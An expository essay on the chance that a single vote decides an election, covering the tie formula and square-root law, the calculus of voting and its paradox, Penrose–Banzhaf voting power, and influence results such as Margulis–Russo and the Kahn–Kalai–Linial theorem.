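# How much one vote influences a close election, and when that influence is worth acting on

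## What does it mean for one vote to decide an election?

In an election between two candidates, one person's vote can change who wins only if the other votes are tied or one apart. Such a close split is rare in a large electorate, so most people seem to have little reason to vote, yet millions do. Philosophers, economists and political scientists have argued about this since the late eighteenth century.

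The simplest case to keep in mind is an election between two candidates, A and B, in which every ballot counts the same and whoever gets more votes wins. It leaves out third candidates, who make other ties possible. A vote for US president has to decide the voter's state, and the state then has to decide the Electoral College, so *To vote or not to vote* (Owen and Grofman, 1984) multiplies one small chance by the other. The simple case also ignores the recounts and lawsuits that would follow a one-vote margin, and whatever a winner might read into the size of a majority.

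### Pivotal votes

A vote is pivotal if it changes the result by breaking a tie or creating one. Many authors call such a vote "decisive."

Suppose you and four other people are electing the chair of a club. Each of the other four can vote for A or B, which gives 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 possible patterns. Two are unanimous, eight split 3 to 1, and six are tied: AABB, ABAB, ABBA, BAAB, BABA and BBAA. Your vote is pivotal, meaning that it decides the winner, only in those six. If each of the four is equally likely to vote for A or B, independently of the others, all 16 patterns are equally likely and your chance of being pivotal is 6/16, or 37.5 percent.

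That is a lot of power, but it depends on the generous assumption that the club doesn't lean either way. If the club leans towards A, an even split becomes less likely. The next section works out a formula for how much less likely.

The order of voting does not affect who is pivotal. When the other four split evenly and you choose A, A wins 3 to 2, and the two other people who voted for A were just as pivotal as you were. All five voters together can vote in 32 ways. Twenty of those end 3 to 2, with three pivotal voters each time, which makes 60 pivotal votes. Each of the five people is therefore pivotal in 12 of the 32 ways, which is again 37.5 percent. In the other 12 ways, the margin is three or five and nobody is pivotal. In a blog post written before the 2020 US presidential election, Antognini says that the group decided such results and no individual did.

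We write n for the number of voters other than you, which is four in the club. The tie probability, T, is the chance that those n votes split exactly evenly.

### Ties, near-ties and the factor of one half

The other voters can split evenly only when n is even. When n is odd, they can come no closer than one vote apart, so your vote can create a tie but not break one. How much a tie helps a candidate depends on how it is resolved. The table gives A's chance of winning in each close case, assuming a fair coin toss settles ties.

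| How the others split | You vote for A | You abstain | You vote for B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| n even: tied | 1 | 1/2 | 0 |
| n odd: A one behind | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |
| n odd: A one ahead | 1 | 1 | 1/2 |

In the first row, the other votes tie. If you stay at home, the coin gives A an even chance of winning, and if you vote for A, A is certain to win. The tie has probability T, so voting for A instead of abstaining raises A's overall chance by T/2. Switching your vote from B to A turns certain defeat into certain victory for A when the others tie, so it raises A's chance by T. In the club, these increases are 3/16 and 3/8.

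The results are much the same when n is odd. Suppose one of the other four members falls ill, so that n is three. Of the eight possible voting patterns, three put A one vote behind and three put A one vote ahead. Turning up to vote for A helps only in the first three, where it raises A's chance of winning from 0 to 1/2, so the overall gain is 3/8 × 1/2 = 3/16. Switching from B to A raises A's chance by 1/2 in all six, so the overall gain is 6/8 × 1/2 = 3/8. Both figures are the same as for n = 4. They match exactly only when every voter is equally likely to vote either way, but in a close race with many voters the difference is too small to matter. Meir and Ghalme (2025) make this point in a footnote to *On Condorcet's Jury Theorem with Abstention* and then consider only exact ties. For convenience, n is even from now on.

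Whether a coin toss breaks ties matters more than parity. In a referendum where a tied vote fails, a "yes" voter who breaks a tie gains the full T over abstaining, while a "no" voter who breaks one gains nothing, because the measure would have failed anyway. The half is then an average over the two sides.

Sources differ on whether the chance that a vote makes a difference is T, the full probability of a tie, or T/2. Owen and Grofman use T, as do Meir and Ghalme, while others, starting in the 1960s, use T/2. T is the right number for a voter choosing which side to support, and T/2 is right for one deciding whether to vote at all. Estimates of T can differ by many powers of ten, so a factor of two seldom changes an argument's conclusion. It does matter when someone multiplies the chance by a sum of money and compares the result with a small cost of voting, such as a bus fare.

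### The calculus of voting

That multiplication gives an expected value. The expected value of an act is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by the probability of that outcome. A raffle ticket with one chance in a thousand of winning $500 has an expected value of 50 cents. Tickets like it pay 50 cents on average, though no single ticket pays that amount, and the average is the standard figure to compare with the ticket's price.

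A vote resembles the ticket, and the prize is having the better candidate in office instead of the worse one. The usual starting point for measuring the prize is Downs (1957), *An Economic Theory of Democracy*. Downs imagined citizens who benefit from government through things like policed streets, clean water and repaired roads, and who ask how much they would benefit under each party. A citizen's "party differential" is the benefit they expect from the party in power minus the benefit they expect from the opposition. They vote for the party in power if it is positive and for the opposition if it is negative, and they abstain if it is zero. Downs thought a sensible voter would estimate it mainly from the recent past, by comparing what the government had delivered with what the opposition would have delivered, because the government's record, at least, is a fact. He counted the satisfaction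 people take in charity as a benefit to themselves, and said this left room for altruism.

The differential tells people whom to vote for. Whether to vote at all is another matter, because the differential is a prize that a single ballot rarely wins, while the trip to the polls costs something every time. Downs saw this too, and in 1968 the political scientists William Riker and Peter Ordeshook turned it into the formula that the literature calls the calculus of voting. A person votes if

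P × B + D ≥ C.

Here P is the chance that the vote changes the result, B is the benefit to the voter if the preferred candidate wins, and C is the cost of voting. Meir and Ghalme include in C registering, getting to the polls and learning about the candidates. Learning about the candidates can be the largest part, and a person may reasonably decline to do it. D is whatever the voter gets from the act itself, such as the sense of having done a duty or the pleasure of backing one's own side. P does not multiply D, because the voter gets this satisfaction whether or not the vote changes the result.

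Meir and Ghalme also rearrange the formula to find the smallest chance of being pivotal that would bring this person out to vote, which is (C − D)/B. Someone with $20 of costs, $15 worth of satisfaction and a $1,000 interest in the result needs a chance of at least 5/1,000, or one in 200. Someone whose satisfaction covers the costs will vote even in a landslide.

D has been the most controversial term in the formula. According to a 2006 retrospective on the 1968 article *A Theory of the Calculus of Voting*, D was never meant to be the main point. The article was meant to show that people respond logically to how competitive an election is, though, by the retrospective's own account, the data for this were weak. Readers focused instead on the suspicion that D made voting rational only by tautology, since anyone who votes must have got something out of it. The suspicion seems half right. If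 D stays fixed while P rises, the formula still predicts that more people will vote in close elections, and that prediction could turn out to be false. But D provides nearly all of the formula's explanation for why anyone votes in a large electorate. If P is one in a million and B is $10,000, the first term is worth one cent.

### The paradox of voting

Without D, almost nobody should vote. Owen and Grofman estimate that in a voting public of eight million, where each person is equally likely to choose either candidate, the chance of casting the decisive vote is about one in 3,000. They call even that figure wildly optimistic for real elections, which are more lopsided. At one in 3,000, a voter with $10 of costs would need a personal stake of $30,000 in the result (or $60,000, if a coin breaks ties and the alternative is staying at home). Few people stand to gain that much. Yet turnout in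 US presidential elections has stayed above half for about 90 years, according to figures that Meir and Ghalme cite. This conflict is called the paradox of voting, or Downs's paradox. It is unrelated to the other "paradox of voting", in which one majority prefers A to B, another prefers B to C, and a third prefers C to A.

The observation is much older than the formula. The French mathematician Condorcet wrote in 1793 that where there are a great many voters "each voter's influence is very small", and that citizens might therefore not be interested enough to vote (Wikipedia's *Paradox of voting* gives the passage in English). Hegel's *Philosophy of Right* (1821) used the same point against popular suffrage. It argued that in large states "the casting of a single vote is of no significance", so people entitled to vote stay away and the election falls into the hands of a caucus, which a wide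 suffrage was supposed to prevent. Hegel's *The English Reform Bill* (1831) added that English candidates had to coax their voters to the polls with badges, roasts, beer and a few guineas. The same essay mentions that the bill had passed its second reading in the House of Commons by a single vote. The count was 302 to 301, so each of the 302 was pivotal, but this was an assembly of about six hundred, far smaller than the electorates Hegel was complaining about.

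In *The Ethical Voter*, Goodin and Roberts cite a B. F. Skinner character who reckons that a man is more likely to die on the way to the polls than to cast the deciding vote. They conclude that no rational egoist should bother voting. But the comparison considers only how likely each event is and ignores how much each matters. It is a good argument only against voters who care less about the election than about staying alive, as most egoists do.

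There are two obvious objections to this argument. Ferejohn and Fiorina, in *The Paradox of Not Voting*, object to the rule itself, because these analyses treat maximizing expected utility as the only form of rational behavior (utility is benefit as the person concerned weighs it). The second objection is that the argument assumes everybody else keeps voting. If all citizens followed it and stayed home, a single ballot would decide the election, so the advice cannot be right for everyone at once. What happens when everyone reasons this way needs its own section.

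A third reply keeps the formula but counts the benefit to everyone, not just to the voter. Suppose that the better candidate would leave each of a million people $100 better off, and that your vote raises that candidate's chance of winning by one in a million. The expected benefit to you, or the private value of your vote, is a hundredth of a cent. The expected benefit to everyone, including you, is $100, which is its social value. Voting can therefore be worth the trouble for its social value even when its private value is too small to justify it. Edlin, Gelman and Kaplan (2007) argue in *Voting as a Rational Choice* that a selfish benefit cannot justify the trip to vote, but concern for other people's well-being can.

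The two measures are easy to confuse. Antognini assumed an evenly split race in Pennsylvania that would decide the presidency, and calculated a chance of about nine in ten million that one ballot would settle it. Using the $11 billion spent on the campaign as a proxy for the value of winning, he got an expected value of about $9,800 per vote. Individual voters would not receive that money, as Antognini acknowledges in a footnote, and he defends the figure by assuming that voters value a benefit to others as much as a benefit to themselves. The calculation also uses the full probability of a tie. If a coin toss breaks ties, the expected value of voting rather than staying home should be closer to $4,900.

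Even the halved figure would justify a great deal of effort to vote, but the benefit to the voter alone would justify hardly any. So we need to estimate how likely one vote is to be pivotal, and how much that chance is worth to the voter and to everyone else.

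## Why does one vote count most when the other voters are evenly split?

In the club, each of the other four members was as likely to vote for A as for B. Suppose instead that each votes for A with probability 0.6. The pattern AABB then has probability 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.0576. The other five tied patterns have the same probability, because each also contains two votes for A and two for B. Your chance of being pivotal is 6 × 0.0576, or 34.6 percent, slightly below the 37.5 percent when each member was equally likely to vote either way. If each votes for A with probability 0.8, your chance drops to 15.4 percent.

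This calculation uses the coin-flip model, which assumes that the others vote independently, each for A with the same known chance p, as if they all tossed copies of one biased coin. Barnett (2020) points out in *Why You Should Vote to Change the Outcome* that a model of this kind only has to give sensible probabilities for the possible vote counts, which it can do even though people don't choose a president this way.

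### The tie formula

For any even n, multiply the number of tied patterns by the probability of each one:

T = C(n, n/2) × p^(n/2) × (1 − p)^(n/2)

C(n, n/2), read "n choose n/2", is the number of ways to pick the half of the n voters who vote for A. It equals n! / ((n/2)! × (n/2)!), where n! is the product of all whole numbers from 1 to n. For the club, where n = 4, that is 24/(2 × 2) = 6.

The electorate's lean affects the chance of a tie only through p × (1 − p), which is raised to the power n/2. This product is largest, at 0.25, when p is one half, so a tie is most likely then, whatever the size of the electorate. The larger the exponent, the more a lean lowers the chance of a tie. The exponent is 2 in the club, where a lean has little effect, but it might be 500,000 in a city.

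### The square-root law

Take the balanced case first. With p at one half, all 2^n voting patterns are equally likely, and T is C(n, n/2)/2^n. The factorials become unmanageable for large n, so everyone uses Stirling's approximation, m! ≈ √(2πm) × (m/e)^m, where e is about 2.718. Applied to n!, it gives √(2πn) × (n/e)^n. Applied to (n/2)! and squared, it gives πn × (n/e)^n / 2^n. Dividing one by the other leaves C(n, n/2) ≈ 2^n × √(2/(πn)), and therefore

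T ≈ √(2/(πn)), or about 0.8/√n.

*Square root voting system, optimal threshold and π* (Życzkowski and Słomczyński, 2011) goes through the same steps. The approximation is fairly close even for the club (39.9 percent, when the exact figure is 37.5), and at n = 100 its relative error is a quarter of one percent.

With a million other voters, T is 1 in 1,253. With eight million, as in Owen and Grofman's example, the formula gives 1 in 3,545, slightly less than the 1 in 3,000 they report. With 500,000, T is 1 in 886, which matches the decimal 0.0011284 in Barnett's appendix. The figure of about 1 in 1,250 that Barnett gives for this case is a mistake.

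With a million voters, the chance of 1 in 1,253 is surprisingly high, about 800 times one in a million. It also shrinks slowly, since halving it takes four times as many voters.

The square root comes from how A's lead changes as a clerk counts the ballots one at a time. Each ballot moves the lead up or down by one. From a lead of 5, the next ballot makes it 6 or 4. The squares of those are 36 and 16, which average 26, one more than the square of 5. The average squared lead grows by one in the same way from any other lead, so it reaches n after n ballots, and a typical lead is about √n. With a million ballots, most cancel out, leaving a typical lead of 1,000 votes, or 0.1 percent of the total. *The Mathematics and Statistics of Voting Power* (Gelman, Katz and Tuerlinckx, 2002) gives the same figure for the standard deviation of the margin. An exact tie is the most likely single result, but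 a thousand or so other results are nearly as likely. With four million ballots there are twice as many of these other results, so a tie is half as likely.

Życzkowski and Słomczyński connect leads and ties in another way, by treating the count as a random walk. When one side is ahead, the next ballot is as likely to shrink the lead as to extend it, so the lead doesn't change on average. When the count is level, the next ballot always creates a lead of one. The average final lead therefore equals the average number of times the clerk opens a ballot while the count is level. In the balanced club, the count is level at the start and, half the time, again after two ballots. That gives an average of 1.5, which matches the average final lead over the 16 patterns. For large electorates, *The fate of the square root law for correlated voting* (2012) gives the average lead as √(2n/π), or about 800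 votes in a million. So a count of a million ballots is level about 800 times on average before the last ballot, even though it ends level only once in 1,253 elections.

### How quickly a lean destroys the chance

Now let the electorate lean. Write d for the distance of p from one half, so that p = 0.51 means d = 0.01. Then 4p(1 − p) = 1 − 4d², and the lean multiplies the balanced value of T by (4p(1 − p))^(n/2), which is (1 − 4d²)^(n/2). When d is small this is close to exp(−2nd²), so

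T ≈ √(2/(πn)) × exp(−2nd²).

The table gives T for three sizes of electorate, worked out from the formula.

| Chance p that each other voter picks A | n = 100 | n = 10,000 | n = 1,000,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 1 in 12.6 | 1 in 125 | 1 in 1,253 |
| 0.501 | 1 in 12.6 | 1 in 128 | 1 in 9,261 |
| 0.505 | 1 in 12.6 | 1 in 207 | 1.5 × 10⁻²⁵ |
| 0.51 | 1 in 12.8 | 1 in 926 | 1.1 × 10⁻⁹⁰ |
| 0.55 | 1 in 20.8 | 1.2 × 10⁻²⁴ | 3 × 10⁻²¹⁸⁶ |

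The range of p in which a vote has much chance of mattering narrows as the electorate grows. A 51 to 49 lean barely changes the chance of a tie among a hundred voters, cuts it to about a seventh among ten thousand, and reduces it to practically zero among a million. T falls to half its peak when d is about 0.59/√n, which is 5.9 percentage points for a hundred voters, 0.59 for ten thousand and 0.059 for a million.

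This happens because A's expected lead grows faster with the number of voters than the chance variation that could cancel it. The expected lead is 2dn votes, while chance typically shifts the lead by about √n. With a million voters and p at 0.501, the expected lead is 2,000 votes. A tie would require a chance shift of twice the typical 1,000 votes, which is unusual but not extraordinary. With p at 0.51, the expected lead is 20,000 votes, and a tie would require a shift 20 times the typical size. For any fixed lean, doubling the electorate squares the penalty factor.

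Bleeding Heart Libertarians' *On the Probability of Being Decisive* describes the same contrast in a formula that Geoffrey Brennan and Loren Lomasky published in 1993. The chance of deciding an election falls slowly as the number of voters rises, and much faster as the expected split moves away from one half. The second effect produces the extremely small numbers in Jason Brennan's 2011 example, discussed in a later section. Uncertainty about turnout barely changes this pattern. When Meir and Ghalme treat each candidate's total as a separate random number, so that the number of voters is not fixed, the chance of a tie still falls like 1/√n in an even race and exponentially in any other.

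A voter's chance of changing at least one election over a lifetime depends on the size of the electorate. *How Much Power Do Voters Have?*, an article written just after the 2020 US election, imagines someone who votes once a year for 50 years in a town of 1,000. If the town is evenly split, the article puts this person's chance at more than 95 percent. The formula gives 72 percent, and the article's figure seems to be higher because it counts results like 501 to 499, which one more vote cannot change. Still, 72 percent is high, and local elections are where a voter has a realistic hope of being pivotal. If the town splits 55 to 45, the lifetime chance is 0.8 percent.

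### Penrose, Banzhaf and voting power

The square-root law came out of an argument about fairness between large and small groups of voters. Lionel Penrose, a British geneticist and psychiatrist, published it in 1946, when the United Nations was new and people hoped it might become a world government (Felsenthal and Machover, 2004, *Voting Power Measurement*).

Penrose measured the power of a vote by how far the voter's chance of being on the winning side exceeds one half. Suppose there is "random voting", Penrose's term for the coin-flip model with p at one half. If the others tie, which happens with probability T, you are sure to be on the winning side. If they don't, your vote can't change the result, and you agree with it half the time by luck. Your chance is therefore T + (1 − T)/2, or 1/2 + T/2, so Penrose's measure is T/2, which is also the gain from voting instead of abstaining. In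 the club, you are on the winning side in 11 cases out of 16, which is 3/16 above one half. With a million other voters, you are on the winning side 50.04 percent of the time, nearly all of it by luck. Penrose doubled the measure to T in a 1952 booklet, without saying why.

Penrose concluded that each country's voting power in an assembly of nations should be proportional to the square root of its number of voters. In a country with n voters, a citizen's chance of swaying the national vote is proportional to 1/√n. If the country's power in the assembly is proportional to √n, the two effects cancel, and citizens of large and small countries have an equal say.

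According to Felsenthal and Machover, the mainstream literature barely mentioned Penrose until the late 1990s. By then John Banzhaf, an American lawyer, had rediscovered much of Penrose's work. The Supreme Court had ruled in the early 1960s that each person's vote should be worth as much as anyone else's, as far as possible, and Banzhaf wanted to know how to measure what a vote is worth. In 1965 he proposed counting the voting patterns in which a person could change the result. He said he was assuming nothing about how likely each pattern was. Felsenthal and Machover rightly object that without such an assumption there is no reason to give every pattern the same weight. By 1968 Banzhaf was calling all patterns equally likely, which is the same as assuming that each voter decides by tossing a fair coin.

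Banzhaf (1968), in *One Man, 3.312 Votes*, applied the method to the Electoral College. New York had about 74 times as many people as Alaska, so by the square-root law a New Yorker was about one-ninth as likely to sway New York as an Alaskan was to sway Alaska. But New York cast 43 electoral votes and Alaska three. When both effects are counted, the New Yorker had almost twice the Alaskan's power over the presidency, and 3.312 times that of a resident of the District of Columbia, which was the lowest in the country. Banzhaf's result suggested that the Electoral College favored large states, though many people had assumed it favored small ones.

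Banzhaf made clear that his figures measure the power that the rules give a voter on average over all possible voting patterns, and leave out how people actually vote. A Republican in a solidly Democratic state has as much power on this measure as anyone else there. The defense is that a court can correct the rules but not the voters' opinions. That is reasonable for someone designing a constitution, who can't know which states will be close in 50 years. Penrose had defended the assumption of random voting on similar grounds, writing in 1952 that voting is "much more at random than it appears to be to the voter". But a person deciding whether to vote this November knows a good deal about how the state leans, and Banzhaf's measure leaves that out, so it is the wrong number to use in the calculus of voting. Even the comparison between states depends on large states having much closer elections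 than small ones, in percentage terms, and Gelman and colleagues found that real elections do not follow that pattern closely enough.

### What the model takes for granted

Two assumptions produce these results: the votes are independent, and p is known and the same for everyone.

Independence makes the ballots cancel so thoroughly. Real voters watch the same debates and lose their jobs in the same recessions, and a scandal late in a campaign can move many thousands of them in one direction. Shared influences like these usually spread the possible results much more widely than √n. They make an exact tie less likely in a race that would otherwise be balanced, but much more likely in one that leans. *On Penrose's square-root law and beyond* questions whether the independent model is valid for many real voting systems. Życzkowski and Słomczyński accept that it isn't exactly right but use it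 anyway for the European Union's Council of Ministers, because the correlations vary from case to case and are hard to model. That seems reasonable for rules meant to last for decades, but it doesn't help anyone estimate the odds in a particular election.

A tie need not be less likely when p differs between voters. Suppose that of a million other voters, 400,000 are certain to vote for A, 400,000 are certain to vote for B, and the remaining 200,000 toss fair coins. The committed voters cancel out, so the chance of a tie is the chance that the 200,000 coins split evenly. That is 1 in 560, about twice the original 1 in 1,253. But this calculation depends on the exact sizes of the two camps. If A's camp were 410,000 and B's 390,000, the chance would be practically zero.

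A real voter doesn't know p. Gelman and colleagues say that a model with one fixed p is not useful because, even when it gets the average result right, it allows far too little variation around that average. In Barnett's example, 500,000 voters each have a 50.5 percent chance of supporting the favorite, and the model gives the underdog less than a one-in-a-trillion chance of winning or tying. A sensible forecaster would give a candidate who was one point behind a much better chance.

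Even a better poll cannot practically measure the split precisely enough to show how likely a tie is. A random poll of 1,000 people in a close race has a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points. In an electorate of a million, splits within that margin give chances of a tie ranging from 1 in 1,253 to far below 10⁻⁹⁰. Reducing the error to 0.05 points, roughly the half-width of the peak in the chance of a tie, would require polling about a million people, as many as will vote. The poll would have to be about as large as the electorate in an election of any size, because the poll's error shrinks with the square root of the number of people polled and the peak narrows with the square root of the number who vote.

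## What does the idea of influence from probability theory add?

Nobody can measure p closely enough to look up the chance of a tie, so it helps to study that chance at every value of p at once. Probability theorists and computer scientists have a theory for this that covers majority rule and every other way of turning votes into a winner. The theory grew out of the work of Ben-Or and Linial (1985), who asked in *Collective Coin Flipping, Robust Voting Schemes and Minima of Banzhaf Values* how a group can toss a fair coin together when some of its members may be dishonest. Each person contributes a random bit, and a fixed rule turns the bits into heads or tails, just as a voting rule turns ballots into a winner. A good rule gives a cheater little control over the result.

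### Voting rules and influence

Heilman's *Designing Stable Elections* treats a voting rule as a function that takes everyone's votes and returns the winner. For the five-member club, a rule is a table that lists the winner for each of the 32 voting patterns. There are about 4.3 billion such tables, and majority rule is one of them. Under a dictator rule, one particular member's choice always wins. Under unanimity, A wins only if all five vote for A. Most of the other tables are absurd because gaining a vote can make A lose. A rule is monotone if this never happens.

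Kahn, Kalai and Linial's *The Influence of Variables on Boolean Functions* restates Ben-Or and Linial's definition of influence. If everyone except you votes by tossing a fair coin, your influence is the probability that your vote decides the result. Similarly, a group's influence is the probability that the group can still change the result after everyone outside it has voted at random. If the coins are biased and land on A with probability p, the probability that your vote decides the result is your influence at p. Your influence function gives this value for every p from 0 to 1.

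Under majority rule, your vote can change the result only when the other voters tie. Your influence is therefore the tie probability T, and in the club your influence function is 6p²(1 − p)². O'Donnell and Tan (2012), in *Analysis of Boolean Functions*, also equate influence with the tie probability and derive the square-root law from it. Calling T an influence is useful because a theorem connects influence to each candidate's chance of winning.

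### The Margulis-Russo formula

Write W for A's chance of winning. For any monotone rule, if all voters choose A independently with probability p, then

dW/dp = the sum of all voters' influences at p.

A's chance of winning rises with p at a rate equal to the total influence. Garban and Steif (2011), in *Noise sensitivity of Boolean functions and percolation*, credit this formula to Margulis (1974) and Russo (1981), who found it independently, and give a short proof.

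The trick is to let each voter have their own probability of choosing A, and to change only yours. Once the others have voted, there are three possibilities: A wins whatever you do, B wins whatever you do, or you are pivotal. In the last case A wins exactly when you vote for A, because the rule is monotone. So

W = (chance that A wins whatever you do) + (your probability of choosing A) × (your influence).

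The first term and your influence depend only on the other voters. If your probability of choosing A goes up by a small amount, W goes up by that amount times your influence. The same is true of every other voter, and when everyone's probability rises together, the increases add up.

In the club, A's chance of winning under majority rule is 10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵. Its derivative simplifies to 30p²(1 − p)², which is five times 6p²(1 − p)², as expected. At p = 0.5 the derivative is 1.875, so raising p by one percentage point raises A's chance of winning by nearly 1.9 points.

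To apply the formula to a large electorate, suppose a million people are evenly split between A and B, and p then rises from 0.5 to 0.5001. On average, 100 people switch from B to A. Each switch has about a 1 in 1,253 chance of changing the result, so together they should raise A's chance of winning by about 100/1,253, or 8 percentage points. The exact calculation gives a rise from 50 to 57.9 percent.

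This is why A's winning chance changes steeply exactly when individual votes have a large influence. Under majority rule everyone has the same influence, so each person's influence is the slope of A's winning chance divided by the number of voters. It is inconsistent to say that tiny shifts in opinion decide close elections but that single votes in those elections have practically no chance of mattering, because the shifts are made up of single votes. In a landslide the curve is flat, so neither a small shift in opinion nor a single vote has any practical chance of changing the winner.

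In *Threshold Phenomena and Influences*, Kalai and Safra call cases like this "threshold phenomena": the chance of an event changes rapidly as some quantity moves through a short interval. Their first example is Condorcet's jury theorem, which states that if voters independently pick the better candidate with the same probability, and that probability is above one half, the chance that the majority picks the better candidate approaches certainty as the electorate grows. The interval narrows with more voters. With about 100 voters, p has to rise by about 16 percentage points to raise A's chance of winning from 5 to 95 percent. With 10,000 voters, it has to rise by 1.6 points, and with a million, by 0.16.

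All of this relies on the votes being independent. Without independence, "influence" could mean two different things, and Häggström, Kalai and Mossel (2004) give them separate names in *A Law of Large Numbers for Weighted Majority*. They keep "influence" for a voter's chance of being pivotal. A voter's "effect" is A's chance of winning given that this person votes for A, minus A's chance given that they vote for B. The two are equal when votes are independent. But suppose everybody follows the same cue, so that either all vote for A or all vote for B. With at least three voters, nobody is ever pivotal, so every influence is 0. Yet A wins whenever a given voter votes for A and loses whenever that voter votes for B, so each voter's effect is 1.

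Häggström and colleagues suggest that effects might help explain why people vote. Effects in real elections tend to stay large however many people take part, and they may be related to how much a voter can identify with the outcome. This could well be part of why people vote, but a large effect is a poor reason to think that a vote will help A, because someone who always backs the favorite in the polls has a large effect without changing anything. The P in the calculus of voting is the chance that a vote changes the result, so it corresponds to influence.

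### The area under the curve

A's chance of winning rises from 0 when p is 0, because nobody votes for A, to 1 when p is 1, because everybody does. By the Margulis-Russo formula, the areas under all the voters' influence functions must therefore add up to 1. Majority rule treats all n + 1 voters alike, so the area under each voter's influence function is exactly 1/(n + 1).

For the club, the area should be one fifth. Expanding 6p²(1 − p)² gives 6(p² − 2p³ + p⁴), and its integral from 0 to 1 is 6 × (1/3 − 1/2 + 1/5) = 6/30 = 1/5.

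You get the same answer if you know nothing about p and consider every value from 0 to 1 equally likely. Then the number of votes for A among the other n voters is equally likely to be any number from 0 to n, and only one of these n + 1 numbers is a tie. In the club, the other four can give A 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4 votes, and you are pivotal when they give A 2.

The table compares the peak of one voter's influence function with its average height, which equals the area under the curve because the horizontal axis runs from 0 to 1.

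| Other voters (n) | One voter's influence at p = 1/2 | Average over all p | Total influence at p = 1/2 | Range of p in which influence is at least half its peak |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 1 in 2.7 | 1 in 5 | 1.9 | 54 points |
| 100 | 1 in 12.6 | 1 in 101 | 8.0 | 12 points |
| 10,000 | 1 in 125 | 1 in 10,001 | 80 | 1.2 points |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,253 | 1 in 1,000,001 | 798 | 0.12 points |

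As the electorate grows, the curve of total influence becomes higher and narrower, but the area under it stays at 1 and is divided among more people. One voter's peak influence falls like 1/√n, while their average influence across all values of p falls like 1/n, so a growing proportion of each person's influence lies in very close races. With a million other voters, about 95 percent of it lies between p = 0.499 and p = 0.501. The value of a vote in a large election therefore depends almost entirely on how likely p is to be in that narrow range.

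### Can another rule give voters more?

The total area is 1 for every monotone rule under which A wins if everyone votes for A and loses if nobody does. Changing the rule can move influence from one voter to another, or from one value of p to another, but it cannot increase the total.

A dictator rule gives the whole area to one person. The dictator's influence is 1 at every p and everyone else's is 0. A's chance of winning is p, so its graph is a straight line with no threshold.

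Unanimity gives each voter an equal area, as majority rule does, but concentrates it at high values of p, where the others are likely to agree on A and a lone dissenter matters most. You are pivotal only if all n others vote for A, which has probability pⁿ, and the area under pⁿ is again 1/(n + 1). In the club, your influence at p = 0.5 is 6.25 percent under unanimity and 37.5 percent under majority rule. At p = 0.9, it is 65.6 percent under unanimity and 4.9 percent under majority rule.

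When the electorate is evenly balanced, no monotone rule has more total influence than majority rule. O'Donnell and Tan give a short proof. Penrose's calculation shows that, under any monotone rule, if everyone tosses a fair coin, your chance of being on the winning side is one half plus half your influence. Your chance of being on the losing side is one half minus half your influence, so the difference between the two chances is your influence. Total influence is the sum of these differences over all voters, which equals the average number of people on the winning side minus the average number on the losing side. For any set of ballots, winners outnumber losers by the most when the side with more votes wins, so majority rule has the highest total influence.

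In the club, the winning margin averages 60/32, or 1.875, over the 32 patterns, which matches the slope found above. With a million voters, the average lead of about 800 votes also matches the total influence in the table. Heilman adds that Rousseau apparently argued in 1762 that the ideal rule agrees with as many voters as possible.

The restriction to monotone rules is essential. Under a parity rule, A wins if the number of votes for A is odd. Every voter is then always pivotal, so total influence equals the number of voters, the maximum possible, as Bun (2022) notes in *Influence and Stability*. But a vote for A is as likely to defeat A as to elect A, so nobody could use this influence without knowing how everyone else had voted.

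### Tribes, and a floor under influence

Ben-Or and Linial wanted voters to have smaller influences than they have under majority rule, to limit the power of cheats. A rule is balanced if A and B are equally likely to win when everyone votes by tossing a fair coin. Under a balanced rule, the influences add up to at least 1, so the average influence is at least one divided by the number of voters. A dictator rule achieves this minimum average but gives no protection against a dishonest dictator. Ideally, every voter's influence would equal that minimum.

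The best rule they found for this is now called tribes. It divides the voters into groups of equal size, and A wins if at least one group votes for A unanimously. *Probabilistic Aspects of Voting, Intransitivity and Manipulation* (2020) uses the example of going to war, which happens if every member of at least one tribe wants it. You are pivotal only if everyone else in your tribe wants war and no other tribe is unanimous for it.

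If there are 710 tribes of ten people each and everyone tosses a fair coin, the chance of war is almost exactly 50 percent. Your vote changes the outcome only if the other nine members of your tribe all want war, which has probability 1/512, and none of the other 709 tribes is unanimous for war, which has probability of about one half. Your influence is therefore about 1 in 1,024. The table compares this with other rules for about the same number of voters.

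| Rule, with about 7,100 voters | One voter's influence at p = 1/2 | Total influence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Majority | 1 in 106 | 67 |
| Tribes of ten | 1 in 1,024 | 6.9 |
| Dictator | 1 for the dictator, 0 for the rest | 1 |
| Unanimity | about 10⁻²¹³⁷ | practically 0 |

Unanimity has even less influence at p = 1/2 than a dictator rule because it isn't balanced: B wins practically every time.

In a tribes rule of suitable size, each voter's influence is of order log n / n. Ben-Or and Linial conjectured that no balanced rule could keep every voter's influence below that order, and Kahn, Kalai and Linial proved this in 1988. They showed that, for some positive constant c, every balanced rule, monotone or not, gives at least one voter an influence of at least c × log n / n.

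The proof writes a rule as a sum. Let a vote for A be +1 and a vote for B be −1, and call the three votes in a three-person election x, y and z. Majority rule is then

½x + ½y + ½z − ½xyz,

which equals +1 when A wins and −1 when B wins. Every rule has exactly one expression of this kind, and the squares of its coefficients add up to 1. A voter's influence is the sum of the squares for the terms that contain their vote. Here x appears in two terms, so the first voter's influence is ¼ + ¼ = ½, which is indeed the chance that the other two disagree.

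Total influence is therefore the average number of votes in a term, with each term weighted by its square. *More on the influence of variables on boolean functions*, lecture notes by Linial, Cherniavsky and Rudra (2005), splits the problem into two cases. If at least a tenth of the weight is on terms with more than about (log n)/10 votes, total influence is at least of order log n, so the average voter's influence is at least of order log n / n. Otherwise, more than nine tenths of the weight is on shorter terms. The Bonami–Beckner inequality shows that this cannot happen if every voter is rarely pivotal, because describing such rare events requires long terms. In this case, some voter must therefore have an influence of at least order n^(−33/40), which for large n is far more than log n / n.

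Drawing one ballot at random and letting it decide the election reduces every voter's influence to exactly one divided by the number of voters. Your vote then matters only if it is drawn, whatever p is. The theorem allows this because the winner depends on the draw as well as on the votes. In a large electorate, it rules out any balanced rule that makes every voter's influence this low using the votes alone.

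Garban and Steif describe a version of the theorem that holds for every p, and combine it with the Margulis-Russo formula. If a monotone rule gives all n voters equal influence, A's chance of winning must go from near 0 to near 1 as p moves through an interval of order at most 1/log n. Every such rule therefore has a threshold when the electorate is large. Majority rule has a much sharper one, with a width of order 1/√n.

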